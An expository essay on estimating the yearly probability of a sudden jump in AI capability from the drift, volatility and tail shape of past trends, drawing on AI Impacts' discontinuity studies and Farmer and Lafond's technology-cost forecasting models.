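# Estimating the probability of a sudden jump in AI capability from the noise in past trends

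## What the estimate asks and what goes into it

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually plot a measure of progress against time, fit a trend line and extend it. Past values never sit exactly on the line, and the size of the misses indicates how large a miss the coming year could bring. A forecaster can use this to estimate the chance of a sudden jump, such as three years' worth of progress beyond the trend in the next year.

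Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives a sense of how large a jump of three extra years' progress in one year would be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, estimates that training compute for the most advanced models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a year with three extra years of progress would multiply compute by 5 four times, or 625-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many standard tests into one capability scale. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A year with three extra years of progress would bring a gain of about 2.2 units, or four such gaps.

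### Drift, volatility and the core formula

Most AI measures grow by multiplication, so forecasters take their logarithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such measure, the length of software task that models complete half the time. It rose from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Measured in hours, about 70% of that gain falls in the final year, and the earlier years look flat. In natural logarithms, every doubling adds 0.69, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line and a surprise in 2020 can be compared with one in 2025. Logarithms also suit the relationship between compute and performance, because each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, according to the same report. A few indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), already rise in a roughly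 straight line and can stay in points. The ECI is a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

The **drift** of the series is its average yearly improvement. Its **volatility**, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly change around the drift, or loosely the size of a typical yearly surprise. Dividing K by the absolute value of the drift gives the **noise-to-drift ratio**, which expresses the typical surprise in years of progress. The absolute value is needed for series such as prices, where improvement means a fall. A **jump of J years** is a one-year improvement that exceeds the trend by J years of progress at the trend rate.

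The formula follows in two steps. In any year the series improves by the drift plus K times Z, where Z is the standardised surprise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A jump of J years or more occurs when K times Z is at least J times the drift. Dividing both sides by K gives

P(jump of J years or more) = P(Z ≥ J ÷ noise-to-drift ratio)

Suppose a series has a drift of 1.0 in log units and a volatility of 0.8. It grows by a factor of 2.7 in an average year, and a jump of one year means growth by a factor of at least 7.4. The ratio of volatility to drift is 0.8, so Z must be at least 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If the surprises follow a normal distribution, the probability is about 11%.

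For three years, Z has to reach 3.75, and the same normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 11,000. Raising the ratio from 0.8 to 1.5 increases that probability to about 1 in 44. The estimate depends just as heavily on the **tail**, the part of the distribution that covers rare, very large surprises, which is thin in a normal distribution.

In the easy case, the noise is normal and therefore symmetric, so a ratio of 0.8 also implies an 11% chance that the series goes backwards in a given year. But a frontier series, meaning the sequence of best values to date, can't go backwards and stays flat until someone breaks the record. The normal distribution is therefore a convenient first approximation here, but it doesn't describe how records behave.

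### How AI Impacts counts years

The practice of measuring surprises in years comes largely from AI Impacts, a research project that looked for abrupt advances in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above extrapolation, and measures its size by "how many years early the progress appeared relative to its expected date". AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

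*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), also from AI Impacts, defines the jump a little differently, as the years of past progress that the same improvement would have needed. Read literally, that gives 100 years instead of 95. The difference is trivial over long gaps, but over a single year it is a whole year. A jump of J years here means J years after subtracting the elapsed time.

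The two measures still differ when progress comes in bursts. Suppose a record stands for three years and then advances by four years' worth of progress in the fourth. AI Impacts compares each new point with the last one, finds four years of progress in four years, and records no discontinuity. Yearly data show three years of below-trend progress, then a jump of three years' progress beyond what was expected for the fourth. The right treatment depends on whether surprises change the level permanently, as the random-walk model assumes, or fade.

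The thresholds also differ. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of ten years or more, so it would leave out a 2007 chess program that it elsewhere credits with a little over five years of progress. Ten years is a very large jump in a fast-growing series. If compute grows fivefold a year, a ten-year jump means almost ten million times more compute than the trend predicts.

AI Impacts also leaves more to judgement. Its researchers decided by eye which stretch of the past counted as the trend and whether it was linear or exponential, and that choice can matter more than the data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, one whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The researchers then judged whether each discontinuity was a clear break with an established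 trend, since a ten-year deviation means little in a series that never followed a trend. The noise-to-drift ratio quantifies that last judgement. A ten-year surprise is two standard deviations out when the ratio is 5 and more than twelve when it is 0.8.

### Jumps, changes of speed and fast smooth growth

After a jump in level, a series grows at its old pace and stays J years ahead of the old trend. A lasting increase in speed raises the drift, so the lead keeps growing. If the drift doubles, the series is one year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three, though no single year adds more than one extra year of progress. The core formula assumes a fixed drift, so it covers only jumps in level. A forecaster who expects the drift to change has to model that separately.

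A sudden jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress often occur together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts found that the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. Nobody could have worked out the new rate from that one flight. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two surprises in a row.

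Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, left forecasters with the same problem. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on the post, Mythos Preview scores about 5.8 points above the trend line on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model is 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead. But the same score also fits a faster trend. Anthropic split its trend at an earlier model and compared the slopes before and after. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the results, the later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one when the split was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times when it was at Claude Opus 4.6. The later slope depends more on Mythos Preview's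 score when the split is closer to that model. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, scored only 1.0 point above the old line. That looks like a return to trend, but it is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and set no record.

Growth can also be fast without any jump. If training compute grew exactly fivefold every year, its volatility would be zero and the formula would give no chance of a jump, even though compute would rise more than 3,000-fold in five years. Smooth acceleration is harder to classify. Someone who fits a straight line to an accelerating series will record a run of positive surprises, as with the *Great Eastern* and its exponential trend. If AI systems speed up AI research, the resulting feedback could produce such a curve. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

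Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on what capability is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump relative to compute, research effort and data, but it does not assume this for calendar time. If automation multiplied research effort within a year, capability could stay on trend relative to effort and still reach a given level years earlier than the calendar trend predicts. The probability here is for a jump relative to calendar time, because people who need to prepare plan by the calendar.

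### Who wants the number

Developers need time to build defences before a dangerous capability arrives. The DeepMind paper argues that less predictable improvement calls for wider safety margins, and that crash programmes after each surprise are too expensive as a general strategy. Its approach can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, frequent or general. Google already keeps a margin of this kind. Future of Life Institute (2025), a comparison of company practices, describes Google's early-warning evaluations, which have alert thresholds and a safety buffer and are run more often or made more sensitive as progress accelerates.

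The core formula can be used to size such a buffer. As an illustration, suppose a developer tests once a year and keeps a buffer worth two years of trend progress. A jump of one year or more above the trend uses it up, which happens in about 11% of years if the ratio is 0.8 and the noise is normal. With a three-year buffer, the figure falls to 0.6%.

Governments take longer to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, from a stall to systems that match humans at most cognitive work, and calls all of them plausible. It says policymakers risk underestimating fast-moving capabilities or overreacting to technical advances of little practical use. Knowing the odds of each scenario would help them decide how much to spend on it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a random model in which ideas arrive faster and faster to show how early a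 response may have to begin. In this model, a response that takes twelve months must start while the average wait for the next idea is still at least 5.59 months to have a 95% chance of being in place in time.

People have long disagreed about whether advanced AI will arrive suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts says this matters because a single party could more easily gain a decisive strategic advantage if one advance put it far ahead. Some people expect a large jump because intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, which someone could find in a step or two. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because society has invented many simple things and large jumps have remained rare, but it regards the wider question as open. The DeepMind paper adds a statistical argument against jumps. When thousands of researchers work on many partly independent subproblems, their lucky and unlucky years tend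 to cancel out in the total. This argument predicts low volatility in broad measures of AI, while the single-algorithm view predicts a heavy tail. Past data can test the low-volatility prediction far better than the heavy-tail one.

### What already exists and what has to be chosen

No published work appears to run the whole calculation for AI, so anyone who wants the estimate has to put it together from parts. Standard forecasts estimate a date rather than the probability of a jump. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), they select an indicator, estimate its rate of change and calculate when it will cross a threshold. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) connects sudden transitions with tail probabilities, but only in theory, and it notes that data are scarce. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts past cases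 instead of fitting the noise in trends.

The nearest thing to an estimate is in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023). Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements to the best result on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021, and modelled how the size of an improvement shrinks as records accumulate. Sizes varied widely around that pattern, with a 95% interval for the next improvement that spans a factor of about 54. Under the model, about one record in 50 should be an improvement ten times the size of recent ones, and the model's actual errors were spread roughly as widely as this implies. This measures how often unusually large improvements occur per record, not per year. To convert it, a forecaster would need to know how often records are broken and how much progress a normal year brings. Erdil and Sevilla also left out trend breaks, the moments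 when slow progress turns fast, because they found too few in their speedrunning data to test a model of them.

Past trends can be used to estimate the probability of a sudden jump in AI capability if the noise model is stationary, meaning that its drift, volatility and tail shape do not change over time. A hydrologist similarly cannot date the next great flood but can estimate its odds from eighty years of river levels, provided the river still behaves as it did. For AI, stationarity is the assumption most open to attack. Some reviewers also doubt that past trends are much use for forecasting jumps at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* objects that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) holds that conceptual breakthroughs are too rare for past trends to forecast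 them easily. They are right about the date or cause of a jump, but a probability estimate claims less than a prediction of either.

The first inputs are a model of the noise, with a drift and volatility taken from past technologies, and then the shape of the tail. The next inputs are the drift and volatility of training compute, then of algorithmic efficiency (the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance). The estimate then corrects for measurement error in benchmarks and, if the data support it, allows for AI being noisier than other technologies. The last two inputs are the degree to which the separate series jump together and an adjustment for AI that speeds up AI research.

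## Fitting drift and volatility to past technologies

Technologies older than modern AI have longer records for learning what ordinary noise looks like. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly unit costs for 66 of these technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and polystyrene. They asked whether one simple noise model could describe them all, with a separate drift and volatility for each technology and one other parameter shared by all.

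Most of the series come from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, whose compilers took whatever costs they could find in the literature. Many have only 15 or 20 yearly values, and many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a single book. Farmer and Lafond wanted technologies that improve, so they tested whether each series' average yearly change differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They kept 53 series and dropped the 13 that failed at the 10% level, including crude oil, US corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year.

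### Whether a surprise lasts

There are two common ways to add noise to a straight line:

- Noise around a fixed trend: level this year = starting level + drift × years elapsed + this year's noise
- Random walk with drift: level this year = last year's level + drift + this year's noise

Suppose a technology starts at 0 and is expected to improve by 0.5 log units a year. After five years it should be at 2.5, but it is at 3.0, a year ahead of the trend. If progress follows a random walk, the lead is permanent, so the forecast is 3.5 for year six and 5.5 for year ten. If progress varies around a fixed trend, the lead is temporary, so the forecast is 3.0 for year six, which means no improvement that year, and 5.0 for year ten.

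The two models also imply different errors for long-range forecasts. If the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical forecast error in a random walk is 0.3 after one year, 0.6 after four and 0.9 after nine, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. With a fixed trend, the typical error stays at 0.3.

A volatility calculated from yearly changes means different things in the two cases. When a technology fluctuates around a fixed trend, each yearly change includes that year's noise minus the previous year's. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 then produces yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.42, and an above-average change tends to be followed by a below-average one. Treating the 0.42 as variation in permanent progress would overestimate the chance of a lasting jump.

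Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk over a fixed trend because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons. Their series are too short for the standard statistical tests of whether shocks are permanent. But in most of the series, years of fast improvement tended to follow other years of fast improvement, which is the opposite of what a fixed trend predicts.

### Estimating the drift, the volatility and the forecast error

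The drift estimate is the average of the m yearly changes, which equals the last level minus the first, divided by m. The levels in between cancel out, so one odd value at either end can distort the drift.

The volatility, K, comes from the same changes:

K² = sum of (yearly change − drift)² ÷ (m − 1)

If a technology's yearly improvements over five years are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the drift is their mean, 0.5. The deviations from the drift are 0, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 0.30. Dividing by 4 gives 0.075, and the square root of that is the volatility, K = 0.27. The noise-to-drift ratio is about 0.55.

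For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance K², so τ years add K²τ. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift as the average of m past changes, which has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years its variance has grown by a factor of τ². With five past changes, uncertainty about the drift adds 20% to the variance one year ahead. It adds as much variance as the shocks five years ahead, and four times as much 20 years ahead.

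The forecaster doesn't know K either, and five changes could easily come from an unusually calm period. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The tails are heavier when the distribution has fewer degrees of freedom, here m − 1.

This greatly changes the estimated probability of a large jump. In the example above, a jump of three years would be a surprise of 3 ÷ 0.55, or about 5.5 standard deviations. The normal distribution puts the probability at about 1 in 46 million. Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates raises it to about 1 in 270. With 15 yearly changes and the same ratio, it would be about 1 in 18,000. The technology is the same in all three cases. The tail is heavier because the forecaster doesn't know K, and it would be heavier even if the noise itself were perfectly normal.

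### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record. They made 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

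The raw errors can't be compared directly, because a miss of 0.1 log units is large for milk and trivial for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in errors that the model predicts for the forecast horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from every technology and horizon should follow the same Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

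With independent yearly shocks, the model failed. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond then let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

yearly change = drift + new shock + θ × last year's shock

The parameter θ (theta) measures autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring years to resemble each other. At θ = 0 the shocks are independent, and at θ = −1 the model becomes noise around a fixed trend. Farmer and Lafond used the same θ for all technologies, because a series of 15 points is far too short to give a reliable estimate for a single technology.

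A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors across all 20 horizons, and the pooled errors then followed the Student curve closely. Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, so the 6,391 forecasts contain much less evidence than 6,391 independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated 10,000 datasets with the same structure and ran the same forecasts on each. At θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets deviated further from the Student curve than the real data did, depending on the distance measure. At θ = 0.25, only 0.1% to 1.1% did, so they rejected that value.

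Passing with θ = 0.63 is weaker evidence than it looks because Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match these same errors. Estimates from the individual series average only 0.27, after excluding eight implausible ones. The value that gives the best forecasts also depends on the horizon: 0.26 for one year ahead, 0.40 for two and 0.66 for ten. The 0.63 may be compensating for something else that widens long-range errors, such as a slowly changing drift. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is well specified, and that they would be surprised if every technology had the same θ.

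The mix of technologies also limits what we can infer about AI from the test. Long series allow many more forecasts than short ones. Judging by series length, US milk alone supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, while the five fastest technologies (transistors, hard disks, computer memory, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) together supply about a sixth. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight, but most of the 53 are products that improve slowly.

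The test gives some support to a stationary noise model, in which drift and volatility stay constant. Under such a model, longer windows of past data should produce smaller forecast errors, whereas older data would make forecasts less accurate if drift and volatility kept changing. Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, and the errors shrank roughly as a stationary model predicts. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though chance could explain the bias up to 11 years ahead. They also found little evidence of tails heavier than those of the Student curve.

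### How autocorrelation affects jumps

Autocorrelation does not change the spread of single-year changes, which K already measures, so the core formula for a one-year jump still holds for a year picked at random. But autocorrelation does change what to expect after a surprise. At θ = 0.63, a new shock worth one year of progress adds another 0.63 years of progress the following year, leaving the series 1.63 years ahead.

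Surprises over several years also become larger, because good years tend to follow good years. If the noise-to-drift ratio is 0.8 and the noise is normal, the chance of gaining three extra years of progress over a two-year period is about 0.4% with independent shocks and 1.4% with θ = 0.63. Over long periods, the typical surprise is about 38% larger with θ = 0.63 than with independent shocks.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, with the same drift and volatility, the chance would be about 1.3%.

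### Noise-to-drift ratios for real technologies

The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates for six technologies and counts falling costs as positive improvement. The values in the last two columns come from the core formula with normal noise and ignore the uncertainty in the estimates, so they are useful for comparison but too low for large jumps.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Ratio | Jump of 1 year or more | Jump of 3 years or more |
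|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 2% | under 1 in a billion |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 3.5% | 1 in 37 million |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 11% | 1 in 10,000 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 12% | 1 in 5,200 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 16% | 1 in 830 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 25% | 1 in 44 |

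Solar modules have the lowest volatility of the six technologies but the highest chance of a jump, because their drift is even lower. A three-year jump for solar modules means a price only about 26% below trend, whereas in DNA sequencing it means a cost 12 times lower than the trend predicts.

The ratios are uncertain. If the yearly changes are independent and normal, the standard error is about 0.07 for transistors but 0.35 for DNA sequencing, which has only 12 yearly changes. In a later version of the dataset, laser diodes lost one year of data and their ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.69, while solar modules gained seven years and their ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.26. The median ratio in that version is close to 1.

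### Faster technologies are noisier

Technologies with a high drift also tend to have a high volatility. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 pairs of estimates:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

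Applying this linear formula to AI training compute that grows fivefold a year means extrapolating well beyond the data. Such compute has a drift of 1.61 log units a year, almost twice the 0.84 of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, K = 0.51 × (improvement rate)^0.72, to the logarithms of the same estimates. Both formulas give a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology that improves by 0.10 a year, but at 1.61 the line gives 1.24 and the curve gives 0.71.

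The noise-to-drift ratio is 0.77 on the line and 0.44 on the curve. With normal noise, the chance of a one-year jump is about 10% using the line and 1.2% using the curve. The data are too sparse to show which one to extend, since only five of the 53 technologies improve by more than 0.15 a year, and those five are scattered. The line predicts a volatility of 0.40 for transistors and 0.66 for DNA sequencing, but the actual values are 0.24 and 0.83. The formula can show whether an estimate for AI is wildly out of line with other technologies, but it can't replace data on AI's own yearly changes.

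### What the later work changed

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) replaces calendar time with cumulative production, assuming that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The paper tests this model, called an experience curve, on 51 of the 53 technologies. Even when given the true future production, the model forecast only slightly better than the time trend, because cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it is almost interchangeable with time. For solar modules, the unexplained yearly noise fell only from 0.153 to 0.145, and for hard disks it rose.

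The more important change for jumps is in the autocorrelation. Lafond and colleagues again looked for the value that best matched the forecast errors. Some methods gave about 0.4, but the answer varied with the window length and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was misspecified or its parameters were changing. They settled for the plain average of the individual estimates, which was 0.19 for experience curves and 0.23 for the time trend.

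An autocorrelation parameter of 0.23 enlarges long-run forecast errors by about 20%, compared with 38% at 0.63. It lowers the chance that solar modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from 5% to about 3%, if the other 2015 estimates stay the same. But 0.23 is below the 0.25 that Farmer and Lafond rejected because it underpredicted forecast errors. The two papers don't settle which value is right, so the probability of a multi-year jump should be estimated with both 0.2 and 0.63.

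Members of the group and other researchers have since used the random walk in new ways. In *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), Way, Lafond and colleagues added random shocks to experience curves to decide how to divide investment between competing technologies. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies a similar model to individual countries and checks the whole predicted distribution against what happened. Its forecasts of wind-turbine costs tended to be too high, meaning progress was faster than predicted, whereas the long-range forecasts in the 2015 test tended to be too low.

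Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of this time-series research and sets out an agenda for more. The group has also moved from forecasting the cost of technologies to forecasting their spread. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast technologies that follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. They describe the method as having known accuracy, but their 90% interval for solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, now lists the performance and spread of AI as one of two domains in its forecasting programme.

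### The procedure and its usual mistakes

For a single series, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Choose a measure whose units keep their meaning over time, and record its value on the same date each year.
2. Take natural logarithms, unless the measure is an index that already rises in a straight line. Reverse the sign if improvement means a fall, then calculate the yearly changes.
3. Average the m yearly changes to get the drift. If it is close to zero, stop, because "years of progress" then has no useful meaning.
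4. Calculate K from the same changes, and then the noise-to-drift ratio.
5. Divide J by that ratio and then by √(1 + 1/m). Look up the probability of exceeding the result in a Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.
6. For surprises over several years, multiply K by √(τ + τ²/m) and then by (1 + θ) ÷ √(1 + θ²). Try θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.63.
7. Repeat the calculation from past dates and check whether jumps occurred about as often as it predicted.

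People often apply the ratio of drift to volatility from cost data to performance data without checking that the two scales match. The ratio stays the same if performance is the inverse of cost, or the inverse squared, because the drift and volatility in logarithms change by the same factor. It doesn't carry over to a test scored out of 100, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. Cost data can also miss improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond's television series records falling prices but not how much better the sets became. A few of their series are prices rather than costs, so changes in profit margins add noise unrelated to technology.

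Averaging a random walk over each calendar year smooths out part of the movement and lowers the measured volatility by about 18%. It also creates a correlation of about 0.25 between one year's change and the next, which corresponds to θ = 0.27. The average θ in Farmer and Lafond's individual series is the same, and many of those series consist of yearly averages, so some of the apparent runs of good years may come from the averaging. Using values from a fixed date each year avoids both problems.

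Dropping technologies that did not improve makes the past look more orderly than it was. With 12 yearly changes, a series passes Farmer and Lafond's test only if its noise-to-drift ratio is below about 2.5, so the test removes most of the noisiest cases. US corn, one of the rejected series, has a ratio of about 8.5. The selection also relies on hindsight, since Farmer and Lafond applied the test to complete records. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known that nuclear power would fail it, but the hindcasts leave nuclear power out. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sources are also biased, because researchers mostly published cost curves for products that had become cheaper. AI likewise attracts forecasters because it has improved, so its past drift may overstate its future drift.

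## Choosing the tail

Drift and volatility describe a typical year, but the tail of the distribution determines how often a series produces a surprise several times the usual size. The table below gives the yearly probability of a jump under four tails. It assumes a noise-to-drift ratio of 0.8, close to the 0.76 slope of volatility against improvement rate in Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Jump of at least | Normal | Student, 3 degrees of freedom | Power law, exponent 2 | Normal plus rare jumps |
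|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 6.0% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 years | 0.62% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.72% |
| 3 years | 0.009% | 0.37% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 5 years | 1 in 5 billion | 0.084% | 0.42% | 0.10% |
| 10 years | 4 in 10^36 | 0.011% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

For a one-year jump, the choice of tail changes the estimated probability by less than a factor of two. For a three-year jump, the highest estimate is about 130 times the lowest. For a ten-year jump, the normal distribution effectively rules it out, while the other three distributions give probabilities between 1 in 9,300 and 1 in 950.

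### How each tail works

A Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, so the table divides it by √3 to give it the same volatility as the normal. The probability of a surprise of at least z standard deviations is then

P(Z ≥ z) = [arctan(1/z) − z ÷ (1 + z²)] ÷ π

with the angle in radians. A three-year jump needs z = 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75, which gives (0.2606 − 0.2490) ÷ 3.1416, or 0.37%. For large z the formula is close to 0.21 ÷ z³, so doubling the size of a jump makes it about eight times rarer.

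Heavy tails make small jumps less likely here. The Student and normal distributions have the same variance, but much of the Student distribution's variance comes from a few very large surprises, so its ordinary surprises have to be smaller. At a ratio of 0.8, jumps of less than about 1.7 years are rarer under Student noise than under normal noise, and larger jumps are more common.

The power-law column follows the normal distribution up to one year, then lets the probability fall as a power of the size:

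P(jump of J years or more) = P(jump of 1 year or more) × J^(−α)

The splice is at one year because that is roughly the largest jump the data are likely to contain. At this ratio, normal noise produces a one-year jump about once a decade, so a record of 15 or 20 years will usually contain one or two, but probably nothing much larger. With an exponent α of 3, the probabilities from three years upwards almost match the Student column. The table uses α = 2, an extreme choice that makes the variance infinite, so the measured volatility never converges as the record gets longer.

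The last column treats large jumps as a separate process. Ordinary years have normal noise, and now and then something else happens that is worth ten years or more. If such events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

The table uses λ = 0.001, the average rate at which AI Impacts found very large, clear breaks in historical trends. This gives 0.1% for one year and 1.0% for a decade. The column stops falling after three years because ordinary noise contributes almost nothing from there on. Measuring the volatility more precisely wouldn't improve the estimate of λ, since ordinary years contain no information about it.

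The tail matters most for smooth series. The next table shows the yearly probability of a three-year jump at three noise-to-drift ratios.

| Ratio | Normal | Student | Power law | Normal plus rare jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 0.095% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| 0.8 | 0.009% | 0.37% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

At a ratio of 1.5, a three-year jump equals only two standard deviations, and all four tails give about the same probability. A forecaster with a series that noisy should focus on measuring the ratio. The choice of tail matters again for larger jumps. At the same ratio, a ten-year jump has a probability of about 1 in 76 billion with normal noise and 1 in 1,400 with Student noise.

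### Heavy tails from the technology itself

Some technologies may produce very large advances more often than a normal distribution implies. For AI, the evidence comes mostly from Erdil and Sevilla's benchmark records. Their model assumes that improvement sizes are log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), and its errors fit this assumption fairly well.

A log-normal distribution suits a frontier series better than a symmetric one does, because it rules out improvements below zero but allows some that are many times the usual size. If yearly improvements were log-normal with a ratio of 0.8, a one-year jump would have a probability of 9%, a three-year jump 1.0% and a ten-year jump 0.008%. The three-year figure is almost three times the Student one, partly because half of the extreme surprises in a Student distribution are setbacks. These figures are only illustrative, since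 Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements per record rather than per year. The total improvement in a year with several records varies less, relative to its average, than a single record does.

It would be better to derive the tail from a theory of how records happen. In one candidate theory, each attempt at a record is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the record is the best draw so far. A result in the top 10% takes about ten more draws to beat, and the new record will be around the top 5%, which takes about 20 draws to beat. If people make attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records should therefore keep growing, by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Erdil and Sevilla instead found that the gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly, both in machine-learning benchmarks and in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. The theory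 could account for this if the rate of attempts rose over time. But with a free choice of both the rate and the distribution, it can fit any series of records, so a good fit would no longer tell us much about the tail.

### Heavy tails from not knowing the volatility

Uncertainty about the volatility also produces a heavy tail, even if the technology's own noise is normal. If the true volatility is twice the estimate, a surprise that looks like 3.75 standard deviations is really 1.875, which normal noise exceeds in about 3% of years. Even a small chance that the volatility is underestimated this much accounts for most of the estimated probability of a large jump.

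The exact correction comes from the way a sample variance behaves. With m yearly changes and normal noise, (m − 1) times the estimated variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Dividing a normal surprise by a volatility with this uncertainty gives a Student distribution, also with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a three-year jump at an estimated ratio of 0.8, and allowing for the uncertainty in the drift as well, the probability is:

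- 1.3% with 5 yearly changes
- 0.30% with 10
- 0.14% with 15
- 0.05% with 30
- 0.009% if the forecaster knows the drift and volatility exactly

So the estimated probability of a jump is nearly the same for a technology with normal noise and ten years of data as for one with Student noise and a known volatility. More data would lower the first estimate but not the second.

These two uses of the Student distribution are easy to confuse, but they require different widths. The forecaster shrinks the distribution to match the measured volatility when it describes the technology's noise, as in the first table. If it describes uncertainty about the volatility, it has to keep its full width, because shrinking it would remove that uncertainty. Four yearly changes give 3 degrees of freedom, the same number as in the table, but with the full width the probability of a three-year jump is 2.2% instead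 of 0.37%.

The two causes can also compound each other. A short record of a heavy-tailed series will often contain no extreme year, so the measured volatility reflects only ordinary years. If a forecaster matches the Student curve to the middle half of the yearly surprises instead of to the overall variance, the three-year probability rises from 0.37% to 1.2%, and a one-year jump becomes slightly more likely than under normal noise. Heavy tails therefore make small jumps rarer only if the volatility estimate includes extreme years.

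### Did Farmer and Lafond rule out heavy tails?

Farmer and Lafond considered whether heavy tails explained their forecast errors and reported little evidence for them. They simulated random walks whose yearly shocks followed Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, and measured how the average squared error grew with the forecast horizon. Heavy tails raised the errors mostly at short horizons. The real errors were also too large at long horizons, which autocorrelation explained better.

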